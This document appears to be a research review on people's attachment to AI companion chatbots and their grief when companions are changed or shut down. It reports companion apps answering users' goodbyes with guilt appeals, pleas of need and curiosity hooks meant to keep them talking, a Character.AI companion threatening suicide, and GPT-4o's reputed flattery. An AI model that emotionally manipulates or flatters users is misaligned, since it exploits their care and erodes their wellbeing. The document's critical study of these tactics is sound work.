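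Ordinary people, by contrast, tend to think that being the same person depends more on moral character than on memory. In *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked participants how far someone would still be the same person after a single change, caused for example by a brain transplant or a pill. Changes to moral character mattered most, more than losing memories or the ability to recognise objects. For *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), the same researchers questioned relatives of people with three illnesses. Patients with frontotemporal dementia, which often changes how people treat others, seemed least like themselves. Alzheimer's disease had less effect, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly affects movement, had the least. Once the researchers took moral change into account, memory loss made no measurable difference to whether patients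 seemed like themselves.

If people judge chatbots in the same way, the woman's chatbot could forget the quarrel in March and still seem like the one she knew, or recall it word for word and seem like somebody else because it had become curt or had started flattering her. *Beyond Human Bonds* (Nikolajczyk, Maier and colleagues, 2026) reports something consistent with this: 12 Replika users noticed the chatbot's memory problems but did not find that they held the relationship back much. Judging chatbots this way would also help explain why some users felt, after an update, that their chatbot had become someone else.

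These findings only partly apply to chatbots. Strohminger and Nichols asked about human beings, who have a moral character of their own, whereas a chatbot's kindness is partly the result of a product decision. The memories also differ, because a patient with dementia loses his own past, while much of what a chatbot stores is about the user. A daughter can insist that her father is still himself and be heartbroken that he no longer knows her name. Similarly, the woman might recognise her chatbot by its manner and still mind very much having to explain again who her brother is.

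## What apparent care and apparent need add to the bond

When the woman says goodnight, her chatbot might say goodnight back, or it might write that it gets lonely while she is away. After the second reply, she may feel that she is letting somebody down by going to bed, which her watch and car have never made her feel.

### Three kinds of reciprocity

People often say that a bond with a chatbot, unlike a bond with a possession, is reciprocal. "Reciprocal" can mean three things here. The chatbot responds to what the user has just written. It seems to care about the user, as when it asks how dinner with their brother went. And it may seem to need the user, as when it writes that it missed them.

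A toy can seem to need its owner without seeming to care about her. The Tamagotchi, which Bandai launched in 1996, showed a creature on a screen that beeped when it was hungry. The owner pressed buttons to feed it, play with it and clean up its droppings, and it died if she neglected it. It never comforted her or asked about her day. Children still took their Tamagotchis to school to keep them alive, and some grieved when the creatures died. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, who studied children with toys like these, concluded that people come to love what they look after.

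| | Replies in turn | Seems to care about the person | Seems to need the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Yes, without words | Yes | Yes |
| Celebrity | Hardly ever | Only about fans in general | Only fans in general |
| Tamagotchi | Yes, to a few buttons | No | Yes |
| Chatbot | Yes, in words | Yes | Depends on its persona |

A dog has to eat, but a chatbot will run just as well if the woman never opens the app again. Whether it seems to need her depends on how someone has shaped its persona. Her watch needs winding, but it shows no distress when it stops, and she can start it again ten years later.

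De Freitas's table of seven features does not mark objects as eliciting care. The Tamagotchi is an exception. It shows that a manufactured object can get people to look after it without conversation, so apparent need did not begin with AI. But a Tamagotchi prompted every owner for the same care, and Bandai could not change those prompts after selling the toy.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) divides perceived reciprocity differently, into replies that fit the moment, a shared history, and the impression that someone is on the other side. That impression includes both apparent care and apparent need, which are worth separating because they appeal to different motives. A user might open the app because it seems to care about her, and put off closing it because it seems to need her.

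### How simulated distress raises the cost of leaving

De Freitas explains the second motive with the caregiving system, which moves people to comfort someone who seems distressed. Suppose the woman already turns to her chatbot for comfort and treats it as having some sort of inner life. If it then acts hurt when she says goodnight, she has two reasons to stay, because leaving would mean giving up a source of comfort and abandoning a figure that seems to be suffering. De Freitas calls this a "double whammy". He points out that companion apps typically make money from engagement, so their makers have an incentive to create this situation.

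De Freitas also thinks it could explain why some heavy users might see less of other people. He suggests that they may be giving the chatbot the care they would otherwise give to people, whereas the usual explanations are that it satisfies their wish for company or spares them the unpredictability of human beings. He expects this shift of care to affect older people who have lost relatives or pets, and so have fewer others to look after, and adolescents, who are socially sensitive before they have much control over their impulses.

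Pets and humans also recruit care, according to De Freitas's own table, so he goes too far in describing this as unique to AI companions. AI companions are unusual in that a company can decide when the need appears and how strongly its product expresses it.

Two predictions follow from the account. First, pleas and guilt appeals should keep people talking longer if researchers have made them more attached to the chatbot beforehand, for example through repeated conversations. Second, feelings of responsibility and guilt should help explain any link between using a companion and seeing less of other people, even after researchers control for how much comfort users seek from the companion.

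No published study appears to have tested either prediction. Researchers could test the first fairly easily by giving some people a month with a companion and others ten minutes, then having the companion respond to their goodbyes with either a plea or a plain farewell. Testing the second would require a long study that measures felt responsibility separately from comfort-seeking.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

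People sometimes say goodbye to chatbots. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, searched real conversations for 60 common farewells, including "gtg" and "ttyl". These appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two other collections, and were more common in longer conversations. A goodbye is a useful signal for a company that wants people to stay, because it comes just before the user leaves.

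The researchers then checked how six popular companion apps responded to a farewell. They had the model GPT-4o play the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion in each conversation before sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six categories.

| Kind of reply | What it does | Share of manipulative replies |
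|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving hurts the companion | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Presses the user with questions | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | 16% |
| Restraint | Acts as if the user may not leave | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

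(The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies fit two categories.)

PolyBuzz gave a manipulative reply to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness companion from a public benefit corporation, never gave one. The reported overall rate of 37.4% excludes Flourish, and the rate across all 1,200 goodbyes was about 31%. On the five apps other than Flourish, about one goodbye in thirteen drew a reply implying that the companion would be hurt, which is the kind of reply that matters most for the caregiving account.

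The audit shows that such replies are common even after a few minutes of conversation. It is weaker evidence that companies designed them. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and fans of a vampire character may want him to seize their wrist when they try to leave. The researchers leave open whether the replies come from developers' instructions, from training or from a side effect of training. They also didn't compare the replies with what people say, and many friends ask "Leaving already?" and mean it kindly. Still, Flourish's record suggests that a companion can do without these replies.

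### Do the pleas work?

To find out, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes to a companion, again called Jessie, and then send it a goodbye message. Jessie replied with either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative lines based on the audit. Participants could then leave at once or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these lines or a neutral goodbye. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app, and the last column shows those ratings.

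| Jessie's reply | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

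All five lines kept people longer than a polite goodbye did. The headline increase of up to 14 times is in messages sent after the "before you go" line. The multiple is so large because hardly anyone wrote anything after a polite goodbye. In absolute terms, people sent three or four more messages and stayed for about a minute and a half.

The plea of need had the smallest effect of the five lines. Curiosity explained why the "before you go" line worked. Anger explained some of the extra messages in every manipulative condition, because people were objecting. One person who received the plea wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Guilt did not explain why people stayed after any of the lines, and enjoyment did not explain the extra time either.

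But just over half of the people who answered the plea did so politely. After several more appeals from Jessie, one of them signed off with "You take care of yourself too". That may be a mild form of caregiving or habitual politeness, like thanking a ticket machine.

These results give the caregiving account little support, but the experiment was a poor test of it. The participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and they said goodbye because the researchers told them to. De Freitas and colleagues had doubted that guilt would matter after such a short acquaintance.

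Another of their experiments comes closest to testing the first prediction. They had 1,160 people talk to the companion for 5 or 15 minutes before the farewell, and the longer conversation made no difference to how long people stayed afterwards. But the only manipulative line they used was the curiosity hook, which makes no appeal to care, and ten extra minutes is too short for anyone to become attached.

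The ratings in the last column suggest that pleading does a company more harm than good. It keeps a stranger less than half a minute longer than a plain goodbye does, and it makes people much more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others about it. After the first experiment, some participants complained on Reddit that the chatbot had been "clingy" and "possessive". The curiosity hook kept people longest, and readers resented it no more than a neutral goodbye. A company going by these numbers would drop the pleading and keep the hook, which is the tactic users notice least.

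But these reactions came from strangers, and someone who has talked to the same companion for a year might take the same plea as a sign of love.

### Users who feel responsible

Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022), in *Too human and not human enough*, studied people who did have such a bond. They read 582 posts written between 2017 and 2021 on a Reddit forum for Replika users. Replika often told these users it was lonely and had missed them. One user felt guilty about not talking to it enough and imagined it sitting by its phone, waiting. Another told their Replika they planned to delete it, and it "began to cry". That user deleted it anyway, then asked the forum how to deal with the guilt.

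The researchers call this *role-taking*, meaning that the user considers the chatbot's supposed wishes when deciding what to do, as people do with a partner. They argue that it distinguishes dependence on Replika from dependence on something like social media. Someone who can't stop scrolling may regret the wasted time but doesn't worry that the feed will be lonely without them.

Role-taking could also make it harder to leave a companion that had become distressing. Some users thought they had made their Replika depressed by telling it about their own troubles. One felt "extreme guilt" at having "raised" it badly, but could not delete it because it was their best friend. This is close to what De Freitas describes, since the same Replika was both a comfort and something to look after.

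People who hoard also feel an exaggerated responsibility for their possessions, so feeling responsible for something that may feel nothing is not new either. But unlike a hoarder's newspapers, Replika sent messages asking users to keep it, and it could do so when a user talked of leaving.

The posts cannot show how common any of this is, because Laestadius and colleagues found them by searching for words such as "depression" and "lonely", and people who are coping well have less reason to post. Some of the users they quote valued feeling needed by Replika. One said that they and their Replika helped each other "get through the day".

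More recent products behave similarly. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and collected chat excerpts from most of them. One man told his companion, which ran on ChatGPT, that he was tired of studying. It replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better. He immediately asked what was worrying it, and the conversation shifted from his tiredness to the companion's apparent fears.

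A woman in the same study tried to break up with a Character.AI companion that had become controlling, and it threatened to kill itself. She was frightened, although she said she knew that it was "not a real person". Another user had based the character on a figure in a book who had a mental illness, so that user may never have intended the threat. The woman had not read the book and didn't know about the illness.

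### Does the reciprocity have to be real?

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that a chatbot can seem to care. They disagree about whether it matters if the chatbot doesn't actually care. The same question came up about brands, though ordinary branded products don't tell people they missed them.

Namvarpour and colleagues studied Reddit posts that a language model had classified as likely to be by teenagers. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though the user knew the chatbot wasn't real. A good account of reciprocity should explain how the user could feel guilty despite knowing this.

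Some critics object that the bond is one-sided and that users are deceived about this. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2002, when robot dogs like Sony's AIBO were new, that people must delude themselves about what a robot pet is to benefit much from it. He thought we have at least a weak duty to see the world accurately, and that such delusions violate it.

The user at school is a problem for Sparrow because the user had no false belief to correct. Smith and colleagues describe a "dual consciousness" in which people know that a chatbot cannot care for them but feel connected to it anyway. They cite a model in which the brain automatically reacts to the chatbot as humanlike before reflecting that it is a machine. If that is right, the guilt could persist much as two lines in a visual illusion can still look unequal after you have measured them.

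This objection is weaker against a worry that the robotics researcher Matthias Scheutz raises in *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots*. He was writing about machines as simple as the Roomba and AIBO. As Monti, Grünloh and Worthington (2026) summarise his argument, the more sophisticated a robot is, the harder it becomes for people to realise that the bond is one-sided, and others can exploit the resulting dependence on a large scale. The first concern is about what people believe, so it again doesn't apply to the user at school. The concern about exploitation still does, because if a company can make someone feel guilty about asking a classmate out, it has influence over them whatever they believe about the chatbot.

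Monti and colleagues used Replika for about two weeks. All three knew how language models work, but they still caught themselves wondering whether there was some intention behind the replies. One chatbot told its user that it missed her and doubted that it was good enough for anything, and she wrote in her journal, "Am I the therapist of the bot or what??" The researchers conclude that such products invite people to give care that nobody can return, which they regard as a subtle form of dehumanisation. Three sceptical academics with free accounts are not typical users, but their lapses are informative because they were sceptical.

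Critics of these bonds don't necessarily want to abolish them. *Examining attachment to robots* (Law, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues, 2022), which Scheutz co-wrote, recommends thinking differently about relationships with robots to keep their benefits while limiting the harm.

Krueger and Roberts's fiction view accounts much more easily for users who know that the chatbot isn't real. A reader can weep over a character's death without believing that anyone has died. Similarly, a user can feel guilty toward a character in a story that the user and the chatbot are making up together, without being deceived or confused.

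The fiction view runs into difficulty when the story affects the user's real life. A companion that begs its user not to log off is asking for more of the user's actual evening, whereas a character in a novel who begs her lover to stay isn't asking the reader to keep the book open. The user at school was also weighing a make-believe partner against a real classmate. The fiction view can explain why these users felt guilty, but it offers little reassurance about guilt that changes what people do in the rest of their lives.

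The philosopher John Danaher doesn't think friendship requires feelings behind the behaviour. He argues that we never observe our friends' feelings, and that we judge whether they care about us by what they consistently say and do. If a robot behaved the same way, we would have the same grounds for calling it a friend. Critics also often hold robots to a standard that people don't meet. A World Economic Forum article (2021) describes a research review which found that many of the most valued human friendships fall short of Aristotle's ideal.

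On Danaher's view, a user who says "I know it is not real" may mean only that the chatbot isn't human. One Replika user in Laestadius and colleagues' study wrote both that "she's not real" and that the two of them "really" loved each other. These statements are easier to reconcile if "real" has two senses.

Danaher's standard is harder for present chatbots to meet than it looks, because consistent behaviour includes more than warm sentences. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants returned to Replika after several years, it told her it had missed her. A friend who missed her might have written to her or asked mutual friends about her. Replika made the claim only when she returned, and nothing else in its behaviour supported it. Danaher also treats some robot deception as serious, such as behaviour that hides a capacity the machine does have. A companion that says it is lonely because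 its maker has tuned it to prolong conversations would arguably be an example.

Smith and colleagues avoid the question of inner feelings by looking at what relationships do for people. They list several things that a chatbot lacks:

- It has no tangible needs, so users miss the benefits of making sacrifices for a partner.
- It hasn't chosen the user, since it gives its full attention to anyone who downloads it.
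- It spends no effort, whereas people have only so much energy to give.
- It changes little under the user's influence. She can affect what it writes to her but not the underlying model.
- It cannot hold her hand or bring her food when she is ill.

None of these depends on what the user believes. The chatbot hasn't chosen the user, whether the user knows it isn't real or thinks it is alive.

Smith and colleagues write that chatbots make only superficial requests, yet some of the Replika users in Laestadius and colleagues' study put the chatbot's supposed needs above their own well-being. People can evidently make sacrifices for a partner that needs nothing. People who support other humans may even live longer, but whether they gain anything from making sacrifices for a chatbot is a separate question. If the students who texted Sam missed having someone to look after, a companion that seemed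 to need help might have satisfied that wish. But a companion that needs nothing doesn't benefit from help, whereas a neighbour who is given soup does, and may later return the favour.

Dogruel and three colleagues interviewed Replika users for *Beyond Human Bonds* and found that they drew emotional benefits from the relationship without expecting a mutual exchange. The lack of reciprocity may be part of the appeal for these users, because they can talk about themselves at length without having to listen in return. A companion that starts to express needs takes that advantage away.

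The views answer different questions. The fiction view best fits what the user at school was thinking, and Smith and colleagues' list is most useful for identifying what they might have been missing. For the comparison with a cherished object, the second half of Scheutz's argument matters most. A chatbot's maker can use a user's attachment to keep her up past her bedtime, which a watch's maker cannot do. That difference remains even if she knows that the chatbot's need is a pretence, and it bears directly on whether a rule against guilt appeals is justified.

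### If an AI system had feelings

If a future companion really did suffer when its user left, the user's guilt would be a response to real distress, and there would be someone to comfort. Deleting the companion might harm it. The *Digital Companionship* users who felt obliged to protect their chatbot's memories, whether or not it was "real", would have been right to be careful if their chatbots were like this.

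If an AI companion really needed its user, "I need you" would not be deceptive, and a rule against saying it might silence someone with a legitimate complaint. But a company that built a being to suffer at every goodbye, and profited when customers stayed to comfort it, would be exploiting both the being and the customers, which is worse than misleading the customers.

Much would stay the same for the user if the plea were sincere. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, many people replied kindly to Jessie's first plea, even though it was a fixed line that the researchers had chosen in advance and so didn't come from any feeling of Jessie's. A sincere plea with the same wording could keep someone up just as late.

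Users couldn't settle whether a chatbot had feelings by asking it. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people saying they are lonely, so a model could say the same whether or not it felt anything. When users asked Replika whether it was sentient, it sometimes replied, "I might be."

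## What people lose when an AI system is changed or withdrawn

In February 2023, people who had flirted with their Replika for months began to get the reply "let's change the subject" when they sent sexual messages. The companion kept its name and still answered whenever they wrote, but many users described the change as though someone had left them.

Companies have since changed or shut down several other AI products that people were attached to, and researchers have studied some of the users. It is fairly clear that some of them grieve, but harder to tell what they are grieving for, because one update can take away a feature they paid for, a source of comfort and what seemed to be a particular individual.

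### From Replika to Character.ai

The Replika change began on 3 February 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered the app to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could get sexual content from it. Replika's parent company, Luka, had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a feature for paying subscribers, for users everywhere.

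*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes what followed. Luka had not warned its users, who did not know why their companion had changed or whether the change would last. Some users who had never paid for the feature also said their Replika's personality was different, so people missed more than sex. Moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let anyone who had signed up before February go back to the old version. Its chief executive said the company had to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". Italy fined Luka €5 million in 2025 and, as Boles reports, still bans the app.

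A smaller companion app, Soulmate, shut down in September 2023. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, collected accounts from its users around the time of the closure. Many described deep grief, although they knew their companion had never been a person. Some tried to rebuild their companion in another app.

The next large protest concerned a general assistant. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, which many people had been talking to in ChatGPT. So many paying customers objected that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model on 13 February. It acknowledged that some users had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth", but said that newer models now had better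 personalities and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

That percentage probably understates how many people cared. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026), so most users could not have chosen it. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is a lot of people. Those who moved to GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had made warmer in response to the complaints, soon lost that model too. OpenAI withdrew it on 11 March (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, 2026).

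ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent shut down their AI companion services in China because of new rules prohibiting services that encourage emotional dependence, according to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen ended its companion feature on 15 July 2026, the day the rules took effect. ByteDance's Doubao gave people three months to move their characters to a sister app, Maoxiang, and said it would permanently delete whatever remained on 15 October. *"Death" of a Chatbot* had predicted in February that rules to protect vulnerable users would cause more such endings.

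Character.ai nearly closed as well. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind the platform down if nobody made a suitable offer. On 2 December it named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder, with an offer of over $32 million. Under the deal described in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), adult users will keep their characters and chat histories, but the accounts of users under 18 will not transfer. A court still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is set for 7 and 8 December.

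*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* lists the lack of a natural end to the relationship and vulnerability to the product's closure as potentially harmful traits. Friends move away and pets die, but an AI companion can keep answering indefinitely unless a company, a regulator or a bankruptcy court shuts it down.

### What users posted

In a 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, De Freitas and his colleagues analysed Reddit posts from around the time of the Replika update and the launch of GPT-5. Boles reports that they collected 54,861 posts from Replika and ChatGPT forums, covering the 30 days before and after each change, and used software to classify the emotions in them. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forums. Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also increased.

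The smaller rise for ChatGPT is what we would expect if fewer of its users had a close bond with it. But the updates also differed in other ways. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance, and ChatGPT's users got a new model that was reportedly less warm, whereas Replika's users faced a sudden change that some took as a romantic rejection.

The 2024 version of the research covers only Replika, but gives more detail. De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from January and February 2023. Posts per day rose from about 93 to 374 after the update. To check whether the mood on the forums worsens every February, the researchers looked at the same weeks in 2022, when the share of negative posts hardly changed. They also found no similar rise in the share of negative posts after an ordinary Replika update in June 2023.

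The rise in negative posts after the update was about half as large in the earlier version of the paper as in the published one. In both, about 38% of posts were negative after the update. The share before the update was 13% in the published paper, but the daily averages in the earlier version imply that it was about a quarter.

A negative post might also be an ordinary customer complaint. To find out what people were sad about, two of the researchers read 100 randomly chosen posts that the software had classified as sad. They found explicit sadness in 65. In 60, the writer was sad about changes to their Replika, and 40 were specifically about a Replika that the writer regarded as gone, though it was still on their phone and answering messages.

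Many users reacted as customers. After the update, 321 posts mentioned a refund, up from three. Only 63 contained terms from the researchers' list of mental-health expressions, such as "I feel alone", up from four. That increase is worrying, but the 63 posts were fewer than one in 150. Boles gives much higher figures from the published paper, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT, but these are shares of only the posts that expressed an attachment-related loss.

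Reddit posts cannot show how common such reactions are among users in general. People who post in a forum about a chatbot are likely to be more invested in it than most users, and De Freitas told Boles that they may also have fewer friends offline. He expects the average user to react less strongly. The number of posts also jumped, so the forums may have become more negative partly because unhappy people who rarely posted came to complain. The software detects emotional language, which is not a clinical assessment. It found more "joyful" posts after the update, but many were jokes, irony and fond memories of the old Replika.

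### Disappointment and mourning

To gauge how close people were to their Replika, De Freitas and colleagues recruited 101 users through four Reddit forums and asked them about eight relationships: with a stranger, an acquaintance, a colleague, a close friend, a close family member, a brand they often bought, an app they often used, and their Replika. For each, participants said how satisfied they were and how much they could count on the other when things went wrong. They also chose one of seven pictures of two circles, ranging from barely touching to almost completely overlapping, to show how close they felt.

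On all three measures, Replika scored higher than a close friend, a brand, an app and everything else except a close family member. But these people also felt about as close to their colleagues and acquaintances as to apps and brands, which suggests some of them were unusually distant from other people. The researchers matched their sample demographically to that of an earlier study, but people of the same age and sex can still differ in whether they would join a Replika forum.

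A second survey asked 120 Replika users about loss. This time the researchers worked with Replika's chief executive, who helped them post the survey on the company's official Reddit forum and Discord channel. Participants considered seven things in random order: their Replika, a pet, and their favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant and car. They imagined that each one had ceased to exist and that they could never interact with it again.

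They then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they agreed with four statements. Two were about disappointment ("I would be disappointed" and "I would feel frustrated"), and two were about mourning (that they would mourn the loss and that life would have less meaning for them). The table gives the averages for four of the seven.

| Imagined loss | Mourning | Disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| Pet | 75 | 81 |
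| Replika | 64 | 75 |
| Favourite game character | 55 | 70 |
| Favourite brand | 47 | 64 |

People expected to mourn their Replika more than anything else on the list except a pet. But they expected to be as disappointed to lose their favourite app, which scored 75 for disappointment, and the scores for the car and the game character did not reliably differ from Replika's either.

This gap matters because people can be disappointed to lose almost any useful product. If a budgeting app closes, its users have the annoyance of moving their records and learning a new one, but they will be content once something else does the same job. Mourning, by contrast, means missing something in particular. If participants had simply rated Replika highly on every question because they were fond of it, it should have scored higher than the app on disappointment too. The researchers also asked about disappointment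 first, so that participants could express their annoyance before answering the questions about mourning.

People expected to mourn a favourite game character only about nine points less than an AI companion that had talked to them about their own lives. This small gap is hard to explain if conversation makes all the difference. Those who regard the AI bond as engagement with a fiction would have predicted something like this.

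Time also played a large part. Participants reported how many hours a week they spent with each thing, and this accounted for about 17% of the variation in mourning. What kind of thing it was accounted for about 6%. So Replika's high score may owe something to the same process that attaches people to their possessions, which is long use. (Or people may spend more time with whatever they already love.)

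The survey's biggest limitation for this comparison is that its list included a favourite car but no wedding ring, heirloom or childhood toy. A car can be a cherished object, but participants were asked only about a favourite, which they may not have cherished, and just 74% reported owning a car. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people form deeper bonds with AI companions than with "any other of their favorite products", but they have shown this only for the few products they asked about.

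A grandmother's watch might well have scored higher than 64. Burglary victims mourn stolen possessions, so there is no reason to assume that people would rate an heirloom as they would a brand of coffee. Researchers could easily test this by asking the same users to name a possession they would refuse to swap for an exact duplicate, and then to imagine losing it. No published study seems to have directly compared losing an AI companion with losing a cherished object in this way.

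### Losing the same individual

De Freitas and colleagues think people mourn after an update because of *identity discontinuity*, the perception that the AI is no longer the same individual. This would explain why someone can grieve for a companion that still answers. The Reddit posts suggest this explanation but cannot show that the perception causes the grief, so the researchers ran experiments.

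In one study, 320 users of AI companions imagined that the company had updated their app that day. Half read that their companion thought and acted as before. The other half read that it had lost interest in deep conversation, rejected their attempts to spend time together and was cold toward them. Some participants in each half also read that the company would let them return to the original companion. Everyone then rated how much they would mourn, again from 0 to 100.

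| The companion after the update | No way back | Original available |
|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 8 | 16 |
| Cold | 51 | 39 |

The cold companion produced far more mourning, and people who mourned more also tended to feel that it was no longer the same individual. Offering the original back reduced mourning by about a quarter, but these participants still gave the cold companion an average of 70 for identity discontinuity, compared with 23 for an unchanged companion. When the companion had not changed, the offer made things slightly worse. The researchers suggest that it made people wonder whether the update had altered something they hadn't noticed.

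Most participants in this experiment regarded their companion as a friend and did not pay for it, so the effect isn't confined to subscribers who lost a romantic partner. But they only imagined an update, and read about the offer without taking it up. A person who actually got the old companion back might feel complete relief, or might never fully trust it again.

The researchers tested whether a company could avoid the problem by making only improvements. They asked 302 companion users to imagine one of three updates. In the first, nothing changed. In the second, the companion became better at understanding emotional language and staying on topic. In the third, inspired by the film *Her*, the companion could now talk to over 8,000 other users at once and was deeply in love with over 600 of them.

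| Imagined update | Identity discontinuity | Mourning |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 18 | 14 |
| Better language skills | 46 | 21 |
| Thousands of other users, hundreds of other loves | 57 | 40 |

Participants agreed that both changed companions were technically more capable, but they felt that a companion with better language skills was a somewhat different individual, and they mourned the old one a little. By contrast, nobody would say that a watch becomes a different watch when a jeweller makes it keep better time. Coca-Cola's customers did reject an improved recipe in 1985, but they were complaining about the taste.

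The third update is stranger because nothing in the description implies that the companion would treat its user differently. Real companion apps already serve huge numbers of people at once, often with the same underlying model. Much of the mourning therefore came from learning about the companion's other relationships. A ring has no such relationships, and an owner who learned that a factory had made 8,000 identical rings would probably not feel that her own had become a different ring.

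The kind of change also matters. In a further study, De Freitas and colleagues found that people thought a companion's identity changed more if it became cold or stopped erotic role-play than if it lost its facial expressions. This fits earlier research on humans, which found that moral character mattered more to identity than memory did. Appearance matters much more for an object. If the woman's watch lost its face, she would lose most of what she recognises it by.

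### Trying to bring a companion back

Many users try to preserve a companion when its system changes or closes, as we would expect if they think of it as a particular character. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) found that when a model update disrupted users' companions, they tried to restore them by writing instructions about how to behave or by moving them to another platform. After the Chinese closures, some users uploaded old conversations to other apps, according to ABC News.

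People who try to recreate a companion on another platform can be disappointed. In Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026), a woman surnamed Chen describes a Doubao companion that she based on her former boyfriend, using recordings of his voice. She exchanged more than 35,000 messages with it. When Doubao announced the closure, she transferred her data to Maoxiang and paid for a new version on another platform, but neither felt the same.

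Chen's companion began as an imitation of her former boyfriend, but over time it had become more attentive than he was and was always available, and she had begun to value it more than her memories of him. She wanted that companion back rather than another imitation of him, and said she would gladly pay if Doubao reopened the service.

Her experience resembles that of the children who refused a duplicate of their blanket, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The children saw what they took to be a perfect copy. Doubao and Maoxiang run on separate servers, and Chen could not move everything that had shaped her companion's replies. She may have rejected the new versions because they behaved differently. She might have accepted an exact copy without hesitation, which the owner of a cherished object would not do.

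When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said it was making no changes at that time to its API, which software developers use to access its models. A ChatGPT user could therefore miss GPT-4o while other people's programs were still running it. OpenAI also offered ChatGPT users settings for warmth and enthusiasm. These may restore the tone a user liked, much as a shop can replace a lost watch with one in the same style, but they will help little if she misses one particular individual.

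### A lost ring and an altered companion

If a woman drops her wedding ring in a lake, she may never see it again, but it is still the ring she was married in. If a diver finds it ten years later, she will get back what she lost. Even destroying it would not change anything about the ring she wore.

When Soulmate closed, its users lost access to the companion altogether, and nothing else took over its name. Their loss was at least a little like that of someone whose house burns down with everything in it. The account of attachment to possessions can explain much of the distress in both cases.

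When the maker of the woman's chatbot replaces its model, a chatbot with the same name still answers her, so the change doesn't leave a gap in the same way. She can't easily tell whether anything has changed, because a chatbot's replies vary from day to day and she no longer has the old one for comparison. If she decides that it has changed, she has to talk to the replacement or give up the conversations she relied on.

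The family therapist Pauline Boss uses the term *ambiguous loss* for cases in which someone is physically present but psychologically gone, as can happen with dementia, or the reverse, as when a soldier goes missing. Having an AI companion altered is more like this than like losing a ring. De Freitas and colleagues compare the Replika update to a divorce, which also fits what users reported, because the companion still replied but seemed to reject them.

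Other people may not recognise such a loss. A friend who would sympathise about a stolen heirloom could reasonably ask why the woman is upset when the app still works. Chen Yu, a doctoral student in Shanghai who researches AI companionship, told Sixth Tone that society does not acknowledge the grief these closures cause, and that users need that acknowledgement to recover.

A defender of the comparison could reply that cherished objects change too. A child's blanket may smell wrong after a wash, or a jeweller may replace the scratched glass on a watch and the owner may regret it at once. In both cases, somebody has altered the object without removing it, and the person attached to it feels it is no longer quite the same.

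The comparison with a child's blanket captures the shock of an unexpected change, but not the experience of being treated coldly. A freshly washed blanket comforts the child less because it smells different, but it doesn't reject her. In the experiments, a change in how the companion treated its user produced a great deal of mourning, whereas an object doesn't treat its owner in any way. The account of possessions could explain this mourning only by adding that the object behaves toward its owner like someone with a character, which goes well beyond ownership, a history of use and what the object means to its owner.

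The fiction view explains this case better. When a new writer takes over a television series, viewers complain that a character they love would never act like that, although the name and the actor are the same. But they can rewatch the old episodes, where the character is exactly as they remember. The woman can only reread her old conversations, so if something new happens with her brother, she can't find out what the old chatbot would have said.

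A company may still be right to make a change that people mourn. GPT-4o had a reputation for flattery, and the new model that users found cold was reported to be less sycophantic. A woman might miss a chatbot that always took her side against her brother and still be better off without it. Luka was responding to a regulator's concern about children.

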